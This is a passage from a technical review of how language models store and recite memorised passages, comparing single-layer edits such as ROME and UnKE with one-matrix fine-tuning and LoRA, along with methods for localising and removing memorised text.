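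If every token of the passage has a probability above one half under teacher forcing, greedy decoding recites the whole passage without an error. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a token can have a probability below one half and still be the most likely.

The two measures can therefore give opposite results. If every token has a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding recites the passage perfectly, but the passage as a whole has a probability of 0.08. At 0.6 per token, greedy decoding still recites it perfectly, but the probability of the passage is less than one in a hundred billion. *Concept-ROT* measured the probability of the passage, so part of the decline it found may have occurred in models that would still have recited the text under greedy decoding.

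Exact recall can also fail when the average loss is low. Suppose 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01. The average loss is only 0.10, not far above ROME's stopping point, but greedy decoding will almost certainly choose a different token where the probability is 0.01.

One wrong token is often enough to lose the rest of the passage. The search uses teacher forcing, which matches left-to-right generation only until the first mistake. After that, the model is continuing from text the vector wasn't fitted to, and it falls back on its ordinary behaviour. In Tarasov and colleagues' 1,568-token texts, teacher forcing gave only about 0.6 wrong tokens on average, but accuracy under greedy decoding was 40%.

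*AnyEdit* describes an attempt to make Qwen2.5-7B recite a worked solution to a logarithm problem that contains a mistake and ends with the wrong answer, 3/8. After a MEMIT edit, the model began with the target's opening words, then applied a different rule and reached the correct answer, 6. The edit was strong enough to affect the opening, but not to keep the model on a line of reasoning it would not normally produce.

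### The norm limit

A cap on the value's length restricts how strongly the edit can push the model towards the target, and that push has to serve every token. A linear approximation shows how this affects long targets. Let v be the vector that the edit adds, with a length of at most R. For each target token t, let gₜ be the direction in which v has to point to make that token more likely. For small changes, adding v raises the token's log-odds by the dot product v · gₜ. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so they are zero when the probability is one half.)

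Suppose that each gₜ has length g, and that the directions for different tokens are at right angles because the words have little to do with one another. The vector that helps all n tokens equally is

v = R · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / (g√n)

and it raises the log-odds of each token by Rg/√n. Four times as many tokens therefore get half as much push each.

If every token starts with a probability of 5%, its log-odds are about −2.9. With Rg = 10, the edit can raise 11 tokens above a probability of one half. Doubling the cap increases that number to 46, because the maximum length grows with the square of the cap. Real networks are not linear, and in real prose many tokens already rank first and don't need to be raised. But the approximation agrees with the 50-token test, in which longer targets were harder and a looser cap allowed longer ones.

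For a broad behaviour, the directions gₜ mostly point the same way. If they were perfectly aligned, each token would get the full push of Rg, whether the response had 20 tokens or 200.

The norm limit has the most direct support of the suggested causes, because recall changed when the researchers changed the limit. The limit is also chosen by the experimenter rather than being a property of the vector. Jiang and colleagues set it at a factor of 4, while Kuratov and colleagues reproduced much longer texts using vectors with no fixed limit.

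### Distance from the edited position

As a response grows, the model divides its attention among more positions besides the edited one. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that tokens depend less on each other the farther apart they are, and argue that the edit's influence fades before the end of a long target.

Fading influence is a serious problem for recitation. The tokens already written can indicate the model's place in the passage, but not which of several suitable words the author used next. The vector has to supply that information every time it is needed.

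However, an optimiser can evidently find a vector that still affects much later positions, at least when it has enough freedom and time. In Subramani and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, a vector added only at the first position recovered sentences almost as well as one added at every position. Single vectors at the start of the input have also controlled texts of more than a thousand tokens.

Distance from the vector did reduce recall somewhat in GPT-2. Subramani and colleagues also tried to recover strings of random tokens, where earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. When the vector was present only at the first position, they recovered these strings much less well than normal sentences. The vector's fading influence may therefore matter most for the least predictable words, and an exact recitation has to get all of those right.

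### Too few optimisation steps

The budgets of 20 steps in ROME and 25 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments were designed for short answers. Sastre and Rosá's searches on Llama 3.1 8B took far more steps, even for 23-token texts. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the step sizes differed by a factor of ten and the vectors entered the model at different points. But a method that stops after 20 or 25 steps may well stop before finding a vector that works.

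More steps can help only if a working vector exists, and for passages of this length one almost certainly does. The search is hard because working vectors can be isolated from one another. Kuratov and colleagues trained many vectors for the same 64-token text, each from a different random starting point. The vectors for one text were often about as far apart as vectors for different texts. When they moved in a straight line from one working vector to another, the model always made errors somewhere along the way. A vector near a working one may therefore produce text that is only roughly right, which counts as a failure of recall.

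A working vector may be easier to find in the middle of a network. Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors in GPT-2 from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books, and all eight searches succeeded for 63 of the sentences. The average of a sentence's eight vectors still recovered the text almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.4. The vectors for each sentence lay close together, so the search had a larger region in which it could succeed. However, these were single sentences in a small model, and the searches had no norm limit.

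Too few search steps can't fully explain the drop at 30 tokens either. *AnyEdit*'s method, which edits a new position for each chunk of text, also uses 25 steps per chunk and handles chunks of 40 tokens. The number of steps needed probably depends on the edited position, and the search may need fewer when that position is closer to the text it controls.

### Layers left after the edit

Only the layers above an edit can turn the inserted vector into words. This is probably why Subramani and colleagues recovered almost nothing when they added a vector just before GPT-2's output probabilities.

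An edit at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B is far from that extreme, because more than 20 of the model's 32 layers come after it. In GPT-2, the five layers above the seventh were enough to recover whole sentences, and four layers of Llama-3.1-8B were enough to get 400 tokens from an input vector. Too few remaining layers is therefore an unlikely reason for failure at 50 tokens.

### Why a broad behaviour avoids most of these problems

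A formal answer can be worded in many ways, so a token that differs from the optimiser's example is usually not an error. Even a real lapse, such as one slang word, does not ruin the response, because a judge scores the answer as a whole. The score therefore depends on something like the average formality of the tokens, whereas the chance of exact recall is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right.

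The model can also recover from a lapse. Suppose that at each token it has a 5% chance of slipping out of the formal tone, and that after a slip it has a 50% chance of returning at the next token. In the long run, the share of formal tokens is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

and this share stays the same however long the response gets. For a recitation with the same 5% error rate, the chance of reaching the fiftieth token without a mistake is 8%. Returning to the script later cannot undo the mistake, so the chance of success can only fall as the passage gets longer.

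The formal text a model has already written helps it return to a formal tone. That text includes the most recent tokens, so the behaviour can persist even if the edited position has little influence by then. In a recitation, the earlier words also make the later ones more likely, but they seldom narrow the choice to one word.

Reinforcement can also work against the edit. If the push is too weak to make the first sentence formal, the informal opening makes the rest more likely to be informal. A broad behaviour therefore needs a strong enough push at the start, but it doesn't need a separate push for each later word.

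### Fifty tokens or fifteen hundred

Kuratov and colleagues recovered 1,568 tokens from one vector with Llama-3.1-8B, which the 50-token test also used. Model size therefore can't explain the gap, but the methods differ in several other ways.

| | *Concept-ROT* | Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vector enters | MLP block of layer 8, at the cue word | Input, directly before the text |
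| Norm limit | Relative to the original value | None |
| Surrounding text | Chat markers | None |
| Measure of success | Probability of the whole passage | More than 99% of tokens correct under teacher forcing |

Part of the gap comes from the measures themselves. The 99% criterion allows 15 errors in a 1,568-token text. At each error, the right token does not rank first, so its probability is at most one half. A vector that makes all 15 errors would therefore pass the 99% criterion but score almost zero on the probability of the whole text, which is at most 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 0.00003. The measures can't explain the whole gap, because Tarasov and colleagues later obtained more than 1,400 tokens on average without a single error under greedy decoding.

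The surrounding text probably makes a smaller difference. In a chat, a model would normally answer the lone word "tartan" with a definition or a question, so the opening of an unrelated passage is very improbable. The first few tokens therefore need more than the 3.1 bits that a token of continuous prose takes on average. Later tokens should need about the average again, because the passage's own words provide the context. Even if the total doubled to about 300 bits, it would be far below the capacity of an input vector.

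The norm limit and the search remain the most likely major causes. Loosening the limit let the edited models recite longer passages. The searches for input vectors could run up to 5,000 steps and stopped early only when every token was correct, a much stricter rule than a low average loss. The effects of layer and position are harder to judge because the two experiments changed them along with everything else. A layer-8 edit with no norm limit, several thousand optimisation steps and a greedy-decoding test would show how much of the gap layer and position explain.

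## Where trained models keep text they have memorised

Language models can recite some passages from their training data word for word without being edited to do so. If a model normally stores such a passage across many layers, a single layer may be an unnatural place to put a new one, which would help explain why single-layer edits fail at exact recall. That explanation is weaker if the model normally stores the passage in one layer.

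Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if the model, given the first 32 or 50 tokens, continues with exactly the next 32 or 50 under greedy decoding. Experiments on such passages can test where training stored the text, where an intervention can stop the model from reciting it, or where an editor could write a new text. These are different questions, because an intervention can stop recitation by disrupting retrieval even if the text is stored elsewhere.

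### Traces left by training

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. Of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data, the model recited 442 exactly for 50 tokens. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss for each weight on 50 memorised paragraphs and 50 others. Many layers had sizeable gradients for the memorised paragraphs, but the lower layers had a larger share of the gradient than they did for the other paragraphs.

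The component that stood out was an attention head in the second layer, which attends mostly to the rarest words in the prompt. Its attention to a word had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the word was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

A large gradient shows that recall is sensitive to a weight in the finished model, but training may have put the text elsewhere. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues therefore examined training itself in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026). They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published many intermediate versions from training. At each version, they simulated a training step on a memorised passage and calculated how much each layer's part of the update reduced the loss on that passage. Every region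 of the model contributed, but the lower layers contributed most. Within layers, the MLP blocks contributed more than attention.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made models memorise new text. They continued training two copies of the same Pythia model on the same data, but for one copy they also added new 256-token passages at regular intervals. The other copy showed what the model would have written without those passages.

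In the 160-million-parameter model, the control copy already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. For the rest, Huang and colleagues copied internal vectors from the memorising model into the control while both processed the same prompt. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control's own MLP or attention block processed the copied vectors. This fell to about 30% for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, so these blocks probably hold more of the passage-specific information.

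Much of a model's ability to recite memorised text seems to come from its general language ability. Later versions of the models, which were better at predicting ordinary text, also memorised longer stretches. Shuffling the tokens of a passage made it harder to memorise for all but one of the models tested. After seeing a passage once, even a model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite only about 12 tokens of it, or 5 if the tokens were shuffled.

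These three studies point to the lower layers, but they used only two model families, both trained on the same collection of text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families by disabling one attention head at a time. The distribution of important heads across layers was similar within a family but differed between families. The important heads also depended on the kind of text. In Pythia-12B, the top fifth of heads overlapped by 68% on average for two passages of the same kind, but only 15% for passages of different kinds, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

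### Starting and continuing a recitation

To recite a memorised passage, a model has to choose its first token and then continue it word for word. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied these steps separately in GPT-Neo 125M. They took 4,047 Wikipedia excerpts that the model recited perfectly and shortened each prompt until it no longer did so. At that point, a single token determined whether the model continued with the memorised text or wrote something else. One set of examples tested how the model chose this token, and another tested what it wrote next when given either the memorised token or its own alternative.

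Researchers searched for circuits that start or continue a memorised recitation. Each circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that reproduces at least 85% of the full model's behaviour on that task. The circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest one for continuing had 14. Disrupting the starting circuit also reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorised token when continuing, from 97% to about 13%. The 14 connections for continuing had only 41% of the intended effect on starting. Starting a recitation thus appears to need connections that continuing can do without.

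The circuits worked only when Lasy and colleagues replaced internal activations with those from carefully matched examples, not with zeros or averages. The researchers also doubted that 14 connections were the complete mechanism. But *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar division for sequences that a model must recall from earlier in its prompt. Transformers used one mechanism to predict the first token of a resumed sequence and another to predict the tokens after it.

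Huang and colleagues tested how long the original prompt continues to affect the memorised text. They replaced one internal vector in the prompt at a time with a vector from random text, and checked whether a given memorised token changed. Some tokens stayed the same whichever vector they replaced, so no single vector in the prompt determined the whole passage. A closing parenthesis, for example, could depend instead on the opening one that the model had already written.

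When a model recites text it memorised in training, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Training has adjusted the weights to respond to the passage's own words, so the words already written can cue the ones that follow. A ROME edit takes effect mainly at the cue word, so the words of the passage do little to renew its effect. This difference may matter more for exact recall than the number of layers involved.

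### Stopping a recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a way to suppress memorised text without targeting particular passages. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the loss is highly curved in some directions, so a small change to the weights in those directions can stop the model from reciting it accurately. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the loss averaged over many texts looks flat along them, while it stays curved along directions that most texts use.

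The researchers estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, they computed two covariance matrices, one for the vectors entering W and one for the gradients at its output. If the first has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the second has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each term is a rank-one matrix with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the terms with the highest estimated curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

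The edit changed the up-projection and gating matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B. Afterwards, the model almost stopped reciting 48-token continuations from its training data. It also recited 16% of a separate set of historical quotations, down from 99.9%. With a competing method, which was trained to remove specific passages, the model still recited 60% of those quotations.

The edit damaged other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote the same working as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual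 recall also depend on narrowly used directions, but acknowledge that these directions could perform precise calculations rather than store memorised answers.

Other interventions stopped recitation by removing attention heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained an on-off switch for every head to find which ones a model could lose without getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues tried removing single heads in the attention layers where their analysis had found the strongest signs of a shared mechanism.

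| Part removed | Model | Passages still recited | Effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-curvature terms, MLP layers 23–25 (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B | 3.4%, down from 99.9% | Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8 |
| Terms with small singular values, MLP layer 21 (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B | 3.0%, down from 99.9% | Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.5 |
| 729 of 1,200 attention heads (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro) | GPT-2 XL | 473 of 5,540 | Perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.2 |
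| One attention head in the first layer (Eichin and colleagues) | Pythia-1B | 6 of 64 | Loss rose by about 0.25 |

A change to one layer can stop nearly all recitation, but the layer that works may be near the bottom of the network or well above the middle, so these results can't all identify where the text is stored. Eichin and colleagues found, for example, that the MLP blocks contributed most to learning the passages, but most of the weights whose removal stopped recall were in attention. One head that affects nearly every passage is more likely to be part of a shared retrieval path than to contain all of them. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

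Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the information needed for recall and late layers turn it into probabilities, which could reconcile the findings for low and high layers. In their tests, the probability of the correct token rose sharply in the late layers, but this also happened for text the model had not memorised, so the rise is mostly part of producing any output.

Recitation is easy to stop partly because every token must be right. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the gap between the model's two highest token scores before conversion to probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, removing the heads cut this gap from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. A smaller gap makes the model more likely to leave the passage. Removing 729 random heads reduced the number of recited passages even further, to 330, but perplexity rose to 147, so a fall in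 recitation alone is weak evidence of where the text is stored.

They also found that a different test of ordinary language ability led to the removal of different heads, and concluded that memorisation is distributed across attention. The evidence from GPT-2 XL is weaker than it sounds, because the two sets of removed heads contained 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads. They must have shared at least 87 heads, and those could have mattered most for memorisation.

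A passage that the model no longer recites may still be in its weights. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M, including one from Stoehr and colleagues that changes only the weights with the largest gradients. After this edit, the original prompts produced an average exact match of 23 out of 50 tokens. When the researchers moved the start or end of each prompt, the match rose to 36. Some increase was likely because they took the best result from many variants, but a model can't recite an arbitrary passage that is no longer in its weights. The curvature edit also left traces of memorised text, since the same kind of test raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

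### Writing a new text

Stoehr and colleagues compared removing a text with replacing it. They first trained GPT-Neo 125M for ten steps to make memorised continuations less likely, while trying to preserve its output on other text. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as changing all of them, but changing a random 0.1% did not work. They then trained the model to produce a specific alternative continuation, which it had generated when they changed one word of the prompt.

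Replacing the text was harder than removing it even when all the weights could be changed, so limiting the edit to a small number of weights can't explain the difference. Almost any change of wording counts as a successful removal, but a replacement has to match the new text token for token. Ten steps may also have been too few to learn the replacement.

The circuits found by Lasy and colleagues showed a similar imbalance on text from a web crawl. Disrupting the 14 connections for continuing a recitation reduced accuracy on the next memorised token from 90.5% to 4.5%. Using the same connections to restore the recitation raised accuracy from 5.2% to only 23.8% according to the paper's main text, or to about 8% according to its appendix.

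But the way training spreads text across a model doesn't prevent an edit from storing it in one place. Subramani and colleagues recovered whole sentences by adding one vector in the middle of GPT-2, and edits to single facts also work at layers that causal tracing does not single out. So the way trained models store text is a reason to expect a one-place edit to work differently from ordinary memory, but it doesn't show that the edit must fail.

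In one respect, a ROME edit resembles the way trained models store memorised text. Its matrix C is the same kind of input covariance that Merullo and colleagues used to estimate curvature, and multiplying by C⁻¹ favours directions that are seldom active on ordinary text. They found that such directions were more active on memorised text than on other text, by 23% for the least curved half of the directions at the input to layer 22.

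The training method also affects where a model stores memorised text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) confirmed that natural passages are harder than random strings to remove cleanly from a normally trained model. They then assigned a set of MLP neurons to each repeated document. These neurons were active whenever the model trained on that document and inactive for other documents, so training on other documents did not overwrite them.

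Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the assigned neurons removed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen documents, and the models still predicted other text as well as normally trained ones. Developers can concentrate much of a memorised text in chosen neurons, at least when training repeats the text many times and keeps those neurons active throughout the text.

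## Making the edit larger within one layer

A ROME edit changes only one layer, and only by a single rank-one term. An editor can remove the rank-one restriction and still edit only one layer, by letting an optimiser change a whole matrix or even every weight in that layer. If the model can then recite long passages, the limit to one layer was not what prevented it from doing so.

### Fitting a whole layer to one vector

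Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, built an editing method called UnKE on this idea. It has three steps:

1. The editor runs the question through the model and takes the residual stream at the question's last token, as it leaves layer 7. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this position.
2. With the weights fixed, gradient descent looks for a vector to add to the stream there, so that the target paragraph becomes likely. This search takes 25 steps.
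3. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights of layer 7, attention as well as MLP, for 50 steps, until the layer produces the altered stream vector by itself when the model reads the question.

The loss in the third step is a sum of squared distances:

loss = miss at the last question token + drift at the earlier question tokens + drift on unrelated text

The first term pulls the layer's output towards the target vector. The other two penalise changes to the layer's existing outputs for the rest of the question and for 20 randomly chosen samples of ordinary instructions and answers. Deng and colleagues call the target vector a key because the later layers decode it, but in ROME's terms it is a value because the edited weights must return it.

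Jiang and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 93.33 for UnKE on UnKEBench, where ROME brought Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers hardly any closer to the target's wording. Deng and colleagues give an example of such close recall from Llama 2. The target was a 106-word paragraph about a politician called Charles Strachey, and the model recited it almost word for word after an UnKE edit. After a ROME edit, it wrote a numbered list of his achievements that included a key role in the Reform Act of 1832, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

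UnKE's score fell to 78.42 when Jiang and colleagues reworded the questions. The third step fits the layer to the vectors that one exact question produces, and a reworded question produces different ones. The gap widens when many edits share the layer. After Deng and colleagues edited 64 paragraphs into Llama 2 at once, the model still scored 99.48 on the original questions, so the layer had room for the paragraphs. On reworded questions it scored only 60.50, compared with 77.70 for single edits.

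An UnKE edit took 22.91 seconds on average in Jiang and colleagues' tests, about 40% longer than MEMIT's 16.37 seconds. Deng and colleagues report that UnKE was faster over the whole benchmark, taking 10.5 hours to MEMIT's 27.75, but their MEMIT figure includes the time to process about 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

The edited models were much better at reciting the paragraphs than at using the information in them. On narrower questions about details in the text, Deng and colleagues' Llama 2 model scored 42 out of 100 for factual accuracy after an UnKE edit, while the unedited model scored about 95 with the paragraph in its prompt.

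### What the extra weights do

UnKE changes about 176 million weights in the three MLP matrices of one Llama3-8B layer, plus the attention weights. But everything the edit is designed to store about the paragraph still passes through a single target vector at one position in that layer. This vector has 4,096 numbers, as many as the value vector in a ROME edit.

A rank-one change to the MLP's down-projection could in principle add the same vector as UnKE. The MLP block's output is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream, so making the down-projection return its old output plus the UnKE vector would have exactly the same effect at that token. UnKE's advantage must therefore come from where the vector is added, how well the search finds it, or how cleanly the new weights produce it, and not from having more room to store the text.

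Editing at the last token of the question probably helps, because that token is next to the answer, while ROME edits the last token of the subject. The short search also limits the edit less at this position than it seemed to, since 25 steps were usually enough to find a vector that produced the paragraph. But moving the edit isn't enough. When Deng and colleagues moved ROME's edit to the last token of the question, its accuracy on a set of short facts fell from 77.9% to 44.1%. UnKE scored 94.3% on the same set.

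When Deng and colleagues left out the term that protects the earlier question tokens, all five of their similarity scores fell from above 98 to below 50, even though they searched for the target vector in the same way. The later layers use the whole question as well as its last token, so a vector that works with one set of earlier-token representations can fail with another. Restricting the third step to the MLP weights lowered ROUGE-L on the original questions only from 98.73 to 93.23, and restricting it to the attention weights lowered it to 90.21, so either half of the layer could produce most of the paragraph.

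The choice of layer also had a large effect. ROUGE-L on Llama 2 was 98.73 at layers 7 and 8, 85.42 at layer 10 and 63.57 at layer 12, even though 20 layers remained above layer 12. Deng and colleagues suggest that by then the stream already contains the model's own answer, which is hard to displace. They also found that MEMIT performed about equally well wherever they applied it, and they take this as evidence that models store knowledge across many layers. Even if that is right about ordinary knowledge, their method shows that editing a single layer can add a new paragraph.

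### Training one matrix on every token

An editor can also train the weights directly on the passage, without a target vector. This seemed not to work in early tests. Deng and colleagues reported a ROUGE-L of 7.26 for fine-tuning one layer of Llama 2, far below ROME's score.

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, traced the failure to how earlier researchers had set up the training. The standard baseline computed its loss only at the last token of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues computed it over every token of the target and used the markers that chat models expect. They trained only the down-projection of one middle layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, for 25 steps. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores on UnKEBench with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The last column compares the model's answers to unrelated prompts before and after the edit.

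| Edit | What changes | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 23.67 | 23.52 | 100.00 |
| ROME | One down-projection, by a rank-one term | 45.22 | 42.36 | 47.90 |
| UnKE | All weights of one layer | 93.32 | 79.28 | 53.90 |
| Fine-tuning | One down-projection, freely | 99.97 | 97.07 | 50.04 |

A score of 99.97 is close to perfect recitation. One wrong word in a 100-word paragraph lowers the score by about one point, so if every faulty answer lost at least that much, at most about 3% of the answers were faulty. ROME's score of 45 is nearly twice what Jiang and colleagues obtained with the same model and benchmark, which shows how much these comparisons depend on settings.

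The number of tokens in the loss made the largest difference. On AKEW, another benchmark with paragraph-length targets, training one down-projection gave a ROUGE-L of 12.19 when the loss covered a single token and 99.99 when it covered all tokens. Training the down-projections of every layer gave 13.45, which is lower than the unedited model's 15.74.

The chat markers mattered too. For AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that divides its rank among the matrices during training, leaving out the markers lowered the score from 100 to 95 on original questions and from 75 to 33 on reworded ones. The size of the markers' effect on full-matrix training is uncertain, because the paper's figures for full-matrix training without them are identical to its AlphaEdit results for a different model and benchmark, which is probably a copying error.

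The fine-tuning that gave the models their recall also changed their responses to unrelated prompts. Their score of 50 on those prompts means about half of the wording changed, although ROME did slightly worse. Most of these changes may be harmless rephrasing, since accuracy on a general multiple-choice test fell only from 64.18% to 63.98%.

The gradient of the loss helps explain why training on every token works so well. One step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix W by

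ΔW = −η · (g₁k₁ᵀ + g₂k₂ᵀ + … + gₙkₙᵀ)

Here η is the step size, kₜ is the vector that enters the matrix at position t, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. Each term is a rank-one change with its own key and its own direction. Training on a 100-token passage can therefore write a separate pair for each token, with keys that come from the passage itself, so the words already recited can cue the next one, as they do in text memorised during ordinary training. A ROME edit has only one such term. (Practical optimisers rescale the gradient entry by entry, so real updates only roughly follow this sum.)

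One matrix can hold many passages this way. Xiong and colleagues trained a single down-projection on 100 AKEW texts at once, and the edited model still scored 99.73 on the original questions, against 75.38 for UnKE. On reworded questions, it scored 49.16, against 25.58 for UnKE.

A much smaller change to one layer was also enough for recall on the exact question. In tests at rank 8, an AdaLoRA adapter on the four attention matrices of a single layer scored 99.17 on the original questions in AKEW, but only 23.41 on reworded ones. An adapter on just one of the four matrices scored 18.94 even on the original questions, so the choice of matrices can matter as much as the choice of layers.

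### Rank and length

These benchmarks use passages of roughly a hundred words. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, tested how far a low-rank change can go with texts of 50 to 10,000 tokens. They trained LoRA adapters on the down-projection of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using one fixed instruction as the cue. The texts came from a long document in which they replaced between 0% and 100% of the tokens with random ones. For each run they recorded the loss reduction ΔL, which is how far training lowered the average loss per token. The results fitted a power law:

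ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

In this formula, r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each model and kind of text. C, α and β are positive, so the loss reduction rises with rank and falls with length. The formula explained at least 98% of the variation in every setting, including a pooled fit over all mixtures of real and random text.

Because ΔL is an average per token, the total amount stored is ℓ · ΔL. If an adapter stored a fixed amount of information, spread evenly over the text, doubling the length would halve ΔL, giving β = 1 and b = 0. A limit on storage thus produces the general shape of the law. But Xu and colleagues fitted the law only to runs whose final average loss stayed above 0.69, which excludes texts that the adapter had largely learned, so it doesn't predict whether a given adapter can recite 50 tokens.

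Xu and colleagues ran their main comparison on entirely random text, where knowledge of language doesn't help. They measured the share of tokens the model got right under greedy decoding, averaged over 13 lengths. With ordinary training, Llama's accuracy rose from 27.4% at rank 1 to 94.7% at rank 16.

The low rank-one average is compatible with perfect recall of a few hundred random tokens, though it doesn't prove that the model recalled the short texts. More than half of the 13 texts had at least 3,000 tokens, and the fourth-shortest had 500. A model that recited the three shortest texts perfectly and nothing of the others would average 23%, and one that did the same with the four shortest would average 31%.

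A rank-one adapter is too small to store the longest responses word for word. A random text of 10,000 tokens contains roughly 170,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on one of Llama's down-projections has 18,432 numbers, so each would have to store about 9 bits, several times the rates measured for trained adapters. A rank-16 adapter would need to store about 0.6 bits per number. For a random text of 500 tokens, a rank-one adapter would need to store about 0.5 bits per number.

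It isn't entirely clear whether these were single-layer edits. The appendix lists layers 18 and 20 for Llama and layers 20 and 24 for Qwen, without stating whether the researchers adapted the two layers separately or together. The plots of token probabilities for Qwen cover only layer 24, which suggests separate adapters. If the two layers were adapted together, the rank-one result would come from two rank-one changes, and each number would need to hold half as many bits. Either way, each edit changed at most two layers.

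### The few tokens that spoil a recitation

Raising the rank did much less for Qwen. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 39.8% at rank 32, 40.2% at rank 64 and 40.0% at rank 128, although the adapter was four times as large at rank 128 as at rank 32.

Xu and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities of individual tokens. Some runs had an average loss near zero but almost no correct tokens, because the probability of the correct token stayed below one half at a few positions while it was close to one at nearly all the others. These positions often remained below one half as the rank increased. In the tests on random text with Qwen, position 153 alone accounted for 28% of first errors. Over 155 runs, the first position below one half had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the position where greedy decoding first went wrong.

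Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, so it keeps working on tokens that the model already gets right. Xu and colleagues changed this with a method they call MemFT. In its simplest version, the loss at each step counts only tokens whose probability is still below one half:

loss = average of −ln p over the tokens with p < 0.5

Once a token's probability passes one half, which is enough for greedy decoding to pick it, training moves on to the other tokens. If the probability falls back below one half, training includes that token again. The table shows average token accuracy on random text, in per cent.

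| Rank | Llama, ordinary | Llama, MemFT | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, MemFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 45.6 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| 8 | 54.9 | 63.6 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| 16 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 33.1 | 47.5 |
| 64 | not tested | not tested | 40.2 | 91.1 |
| 128 | not tested | not tested | 40.0 | 100.0 |

Changing only the weighting of the tokens took the same rank-128 adapter from 40% to 100% on the same texts. The adapter therefore had enough capacity for all the texts, but ordinary training did not use all of it. This also casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' description of the stubborn positions as intrinsically hard, because the adapter learned them when the loss concentrated on them, even though making the adapter larger had not been enough.

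At rank 1, the new loss made almost no difference, as expected if the longest texts exceed what the adapter can hold. A more elaborate version that concentrates on the tokens around the first error raised Llama's rank-1 accuracy to 32.5%. At rank 16, this version reached only 81.1%, worse than ordinary training, so the paper's claim that both versions consistently do better is too strong.

MemFT's focus on exact tokens didn't make the adapters worse at learning a general rule. After training on 500 examples of the function 3x + 5y + 7, a rank-one adapter for Qwen answered 34% of new cases correctly with MemFT and 19% with ordinary training.

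### Many short items

Rank matters most when an adapter has to answer many different prompts. Xu and colleagues also trained adapters on invented phone books, in which each name is a cue for one number. Here they adapted the whole MLP block of a single layer, and each phone book contained 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of numbers. With ordinary training, Llama recalled 0.5% of the numbers at rank 1 and 59.3% at rank 64. With the more elaborate version of MemFT, it recalled all of them at rank 64.

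Recalling phone numbers for thousands of names requires many distinguishable outputs, but a rank-one change to a matrix shifts the output in the same direction for every name, varying only in strength. Distance from the cue is not the difficulty, because a phone number is only a few tokens long. Reciting one long passage for one cue doesn't require the edit to produce as many distinct outputs, because the passage's own words can vary the input from token to token.

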